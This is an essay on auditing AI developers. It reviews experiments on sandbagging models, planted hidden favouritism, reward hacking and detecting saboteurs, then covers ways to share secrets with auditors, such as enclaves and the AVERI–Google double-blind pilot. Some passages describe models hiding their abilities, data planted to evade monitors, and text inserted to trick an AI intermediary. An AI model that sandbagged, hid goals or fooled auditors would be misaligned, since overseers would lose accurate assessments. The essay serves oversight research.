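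Training on one correct answer to a test always brought out the sandbagging models' full ability on that test. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. But an auditor assessing how dangerous a model could be needs to know its full ability more than its reasons for concealing it, and permission to train the model would help a lot with that. However, these models had learned to underperform in a fairly simple way, and the full ability of a model that underperformed for its own purposes might be harder to bring out.

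### Tests of access to data, code and instructions

Experiments on access to training data, code or instructions are hard to find. In the clearest one, Lamerton and Roger trained models to secretly favour a particular person in certain circumstances, then compared several ways of discovering this. Black-box auditors who didn't know whom the model favoured found nothing with the standard techniques. Auditors who did know succeeded in at most 17% of attempts with any one technique.

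Lamerton and Roger also had a language model read 100 random examples from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven examples with the worst rating were planted. When 3.1% was planted, one of the three examples with the worst rating was. One such example would be enough to start an investigation, so reading the data worked, while questioning the model mostly failed.

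But the planted share was large. If one example in a million were planted, an auditor reading at random would have to read about three million examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading the data this way is therefore more promising for the smaller sets used in fine-tuning than for pre-training text. Lamerton and Roger also warn that someone could design planted examples to look harmless to a monitor.

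In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor codebases, descriptions of the model's tools and the real standing instructions a developer gives its model. A measure of how closely the audits resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. The extra access may still be worth having, since a clean result means more if the model had less reason to suspect a test.

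The instructions in these experiments were the ones a model receives when people use it. None of the experiments gave auditors the guidelines for human raters, the raters' choices or the reward code, so the case for giving auditors access to them still rests on argument and on examples such as Facebook's ranking formula.

### What if the developer has something to hide?

In all of these experiments, the people who planted the fault also gave the auditors the right model and, where they shared training data, the real data. A developer with something to hide could supply a cleaner version of the model, delete the worst examples from the data or give the auditor too little time. The success rates with deep access are therefore probably higher than auditors would achieve with a dishonest developer. The failures with shallow access are more likely to carry over, because an auditor who can't find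 a fault by querying a model when everyone is cooperating has little reason to expect better when they aren't.

The manipulation task comes closest to simulating a dishonest developer, but the forger only passed on the model's genuine calculations for another input, so the probe could look for a mismatch with the query. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers convincingly would be harder than faking an answer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their models in that task had only five inputs and a few dozen artificial neurons. Taylor and colleagues did not let the team that prepared their models train them to defeat tools that read activations, though earlier work has shown that such training is possible.

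The experiments may in some respects be too pessimistic about auditing honest developers. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models to underperform on purpose, and that accidental faults may be easier to detect. But accidental faults could also be harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model and may leave clear traces, whereas a fault that develops gradually over a long training run could be more diffuse. Models trained to misbehave openly seem to be easier to catch. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its own audits before release could catch an "overt saboteur", though it was examining its own models with as much access as it wanted.

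Auditors in these games also know that someone may have planted a fault. An auditor visiting a real developer may expect to find nothing and so stop earlier.

A better test of access for this purpose would have one team play the developer and choose which records to hand over. Some auditors would get only those records, while others could demand records they chose themselves. If the second group found many more faults, legislators would have direct evidence for giving auditors the right to choose which records they see.

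## Giving auditors access while protecting secrets

Even an honest developer would worry about letting auditors choose which records they see, because some records could do real damage if the wrong people obtained them. Several methods let auditors use such records without taking copies away, but each requires the auditor to accept something without verifying it.

### What could leak

The weights would be the most serious loss. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that a leading model's weights take a massive investment to produce and give the model abilities that could be dangerous. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer could never get the file back.

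A developer's ideas are harder to guard than its model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the developer's network let an auditor's machine send out only a gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 1,000 days. But an improvement to the training method may fit into one sentence, which an auditor can remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass such knowledge to a rival. Even limited access can reveal secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the word probabilities it returns.

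Users' conversations with a model may also include private medical or business details that they never agreed to show an auditor. Anthropic withholds customer data from METR, which protects those users but leaves METR more dependent on the company's account of how people misuse its models.

An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns how to get past its safeguards. A malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Accidents are probably more common than deliberate misuse. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which it reported in July 2026. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the company imposed new requirements on outside testers before resuming the evaluations.

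### How strong is the trade-secret argument?

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year, through dishonesty, carelessness or a hacked laptop. If 1,000 employees know the secret, the chance of a leak is about 63%, and six evaluators add only about 0.2 percentage points. If 20 employees know it, the chance is about 2%, and six evaluators raise it to 2.6%, an increase of almost a third. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong argument against showing evaluators closely held secrets, but a weak one against showing them documents that much of the company can read.

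Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their security. Sharing a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally end its protection under US law, which requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep it secret. But AI evaluators can pose a risk that accountants don't, since an accountant can't rebuild a client's product from its profit margins. An evaluator may well have the skills to use what they learn and may later work for a competitor.

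The same information can matter to both rivals and auditors. Infobae reports that Anthropic regards details of its computing power as commercially sensitive, but an auditor looking for undisclosed training runs would need those details. A developer that objects to sharing a record should therefore have to explain why none of the methods below would protect it.

### Reading rooms and company laptops

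In the simplest arrangement, auditors read documents in a room at the developer's offices and can't take copies away. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including escorts, background checks and reports of anything unusual. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

A reading room stops people from copying files, though not from remembering them. The auditor has to trust that the documents are genuine and complete, but a dishonest developer could remove or rewrite the worst ones before the visit. The auditor can make this harder by asking for an index of all the records and picking from it at random. The developer could also give the auditor a hash of each record when it is created. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and practically any change to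 the file changes it. With the hash of last spring's minutes, an auditor who couldn't read them at the time could later tell whether someone had edited them, but not whether they were accurate when written.

Embedded evaluators need to search widely, so a reading room doesn't suit them. The METR team at Anthropic uses company hardware. Company hardware lets a developer record which files evaluators open and automatically close their accounts when the work ends. Charnock and colleagues also mention "least privilege access", which limits people to the information their role requires. That is sensible security practice, but in an audit it lets the audited company decide what the auditor's role requires.

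Logging also shows the developer what the auditor suspects. If an evaluator opens the same incident report four times in a week, the managers involved could prepare their explanations. The developer could give the logs to a security team allowed to read them only after a suspected leak, though the auditor would have to trust the team to follow that rule. A dishonest developer could also hide folders from the auditor's account. The auditor might detect this by asking employees to run the same searches on their own laptops and comparing the results.

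### Sending the question to the data

Auditors often need an answer from the data more than the data itself. They can write a program, have the developer run it on its own machines, and receive only the result.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing private data, tested a way for an evaluator to search a private dataset without seeing it. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted a non-public training set of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the set contained information about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The evaluator wrote and tested a search program using mock data with the same structure but no real content. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real data, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged, and released only a summary.

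The search for a soil bacterium found 79% of the relevant documents. The search for influenza found only 57%, and about four in five of the documents it returned were irrelevant. Because the evaluator couldn't read the documents, it would have had trouble noticing these errors in a real audit. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators need to measure how well their methods work before running them remotely.

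In this arrangement the auditor trusts the developer to run the right program on the right data. A dishonest developer could delete the worst documents beforehand, search an older data set, or alter the summary. EleutherAI left it to future work to find a way to prove that the developer ran the program honestly. An auditor could catch crude cheating by searching for text it knows the developer collected.

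Apollo Research has proposed similar methods for studying models during training. According to MINT Lab, an evaluator could send its grading prompts to the developer, which would score the model's transcripts itself. Or Apollo could read the transcripts on developer-controlled machines that limit how much data can leave. The second method exposes more of the developer's secrets but relies much less on the developer's honesty.

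### Intermediaries

Another option is for someone both sides trust to read the secret material and pass on only a conclusion. A human intermediary, such as a retired engineer, could do this for a single dispute. But the auditor would then have to rely on that person's competence and independence, and, as with auditors, someone would have to decide who should choose the intermediary.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. If the developer ran the system, the auditor would learn only what the developer's own software reported. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes how to avoid this by running an AI model with public weights inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The developer and the auditor both sign a plan that fixes the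 inputs, the questions and the permitted output. The output might be a weekly yes or no on whether the developer is training on its model's reasoning traces, so the auditor would learn at most 52 bits a year.

The developer could insert text into its records to trick the AI intermediary into giving the wrong answer. Since the intermediary's weights are public, the developer could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. One defence is to choose the intermediary at random from several models when the check runs. A trick that works on two of five models would then succeed only 40% of the time, and a failed attempt might expose the developer.

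More fundamentally, the check covers only the records the developer connects to it. It can show that one training pipeline meets the agreed condition, but it can't rule out other pipelines. Under the proposal, a human auditor therefore looks around the company first, decides which questions matter, and returns periodically to check that the pipelines are still connected. The demonstration version is also far from ready, because anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

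### Enclaves and mathematical proofs

A chip with a secure enclave contains secret keys that its manufacturer put there. It encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory, and it signs a hash of the software running inside. This signed statement is called an attestation. An outsider can compare the hash with the hash of the software they expect and refuse to send data if the two differ.

Trask and colleagues explain that this protects a customer from a cloud company unless the company colludes with the chip manufacturer. It doesn't protect against flaws in the approved software or the chip. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* says researchers regularly find "side-channel" weaknesses, which let attackers infer secrets indirectly, for example from the timing of a computation. It predicts that they will find more and recommends several layers of protection.

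Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead of special chips to let a developer prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. For example, the developer could prove that a particular model, identified by a hash of its weights, produced a reported test score. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's computers, but a proof about one model reveals nothing about a worse model that the developer didn't mention. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large computations.

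### The AVERI–Google pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a "double-blind" test of one of its models, in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluator couldn't see the weights. It worked with AVERI, OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.

Test questions need protecting because they can leak into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of this for about half of the 31 models it examined. Evaluators usually test a model over the internet, which means sending their questions to the developer and relying on its promise not to keep them. The only alternative was to ask for the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a readable copy of a leading model's weights so that an evaluator could keep its questions private.

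In this design, either the developer or the evaluator starts an enclave, and both check its attestation. Each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise with. Then the developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and testing code. The enclave runs the code only after both parties have approved it, and sends the result to the recipients they agreed on. The party that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special control over it.

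The AI developer and the evaluator may both want to keep parts of their code secret, so neither can read everything before approving it. Instead, each can black out sections, provided that those sections use only basic operations from an approved list. The list includes multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over the network. A program checks that the hidden sections follow this rule, so the evaluator can approve code it can't read, knowing that the hidden part can't send the evaluator's prompts out.

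AVERI used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, with MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself. According to MINT Lab, AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other companies. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

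The pilot showed that organisations would use the method with real secrets. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AISI in 2024 used only public material, including a very old model, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Trask and colleagues estimated that the method requires less than 5% extra computing, citing earlier measurements of the hardware. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

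The public learned nothing about how safe the model is, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score. The model also fit on a single chip, while the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

The secrecy was also weaker than the design was meant to provide. Rewriting the model's code to use only publicly available components would have taken Google's engineers too long, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild Google's enclave operating system to check that it matches the published source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

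Google owned the model under test, supplied the cloud and ran the service that attested to the enclave. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is true if Google's unread code and its attestation service work as Google says, and nothing suggests that they don't. But an enclave is mainly meant to remove the need to trust the company that runs the computer. Using another company's cloud would reduce this dependence on Google.

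The design also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Comparing the enclave model's answers with the public product's would expose a crude swap, but it might miss a careful one in which the two models differ only on dangerous subjects.

So far, the method has done more to protect evaluators' secrets than to extend their access. AVERI saw only prompts and answers, not training data or annotator instructions. The method is still valuable because a developer can't train a model to pass a test the developer has never seen, and governments could use classified questions. In principle, the same kind of enclave could also run an auditor's program on reward models or training data, which would address the weakness in EleutherAI's experiment.

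### What evaluators owe developers

Developers can reasonably expect evaluators to guard secrets about as well as the developers do. METR has published its measures, as of February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the people evaluating a model can query it or read its answers.

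New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as putting a model's name in a calendar entry or confirming that METR does not have access to something. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its computers run only approved programs, and automated systems monitor the logs for signs of a break-in. Outside experts advise METR on security, which it tests at least once a year. METR has also passed a SOC 2 Type I assessment, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date. A Type II assessment, which checks whether the controls worked over several months, would reassure developers more.

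Some of METR's rules limit what its staff can tell the public. Staff may point out that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends. But except in official communications, they should avoid saying, for example, that no company has a model close to some level of ability, since listeners could infer what METR has seen. This is a reasonable precaution, but it keeps some of the best-informed people outside the companies from speaking freely.

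Small evaluators would struggle to copy these measures. A group of three is too small to restrict a project to some of its members, and a university team may not be able to afford security staff. Strict security requirements would therefore reduce an already small supply of evaluators, unless someone else provided them with secure offices and computers. A public body could do this without influencing the evaluators' conclusions.

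### Would an appointed auditor need legal powers?

When a developer chooses its evaluator, their contract grants access and requires secrecy. An auditor appointed by a regulator may have no contract with the developer, so legislators would need to establish both in law. European and Illinois law already give some auditors rights of access, but auditors would also need the power to question staff, inspect the systems that produce the records and choose their own samples. The law would have to punish developers for withholding or falsifying evidence, because a developer could defeat almost every method described above by supplying the wrong material.

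A contract can give auditors broad access, as METR's does at Anthropic, but only as far as the developer agrees. MINT Lab reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. An investigator with legal powers could have examined the training records to pursue that question.

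If the law gives auditors powers to see developers' secrets, it would also have to require them to keep those secrets. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, but this generally doesn't cover private firms that a regulator hires. A law on AI audits could extend a similar duty to appointed auditors and their staff, and bar them from working for a competitor for a period. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit evaluators. The authorities could then check an auditor's security once, so that each developer wouldn't have to.

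The secrecy duty would need exceptions so that an auditor that finds a serious danger can tell the regulator, even if the explanation reveals a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see unredacted reports in some cases and want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Without that protection, a small evaluator might leave out an important finding because it couldn't afford to defend itself in court.

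Someone also has to settle disputes about what counts as a secret. Under a contract, the developer usually makes the first decision and often the final one. A law could let a judge or regulator read the disputed passage in private and decide whether to publish it. The judge or regulator would need technical advice, which should not come from the developer.
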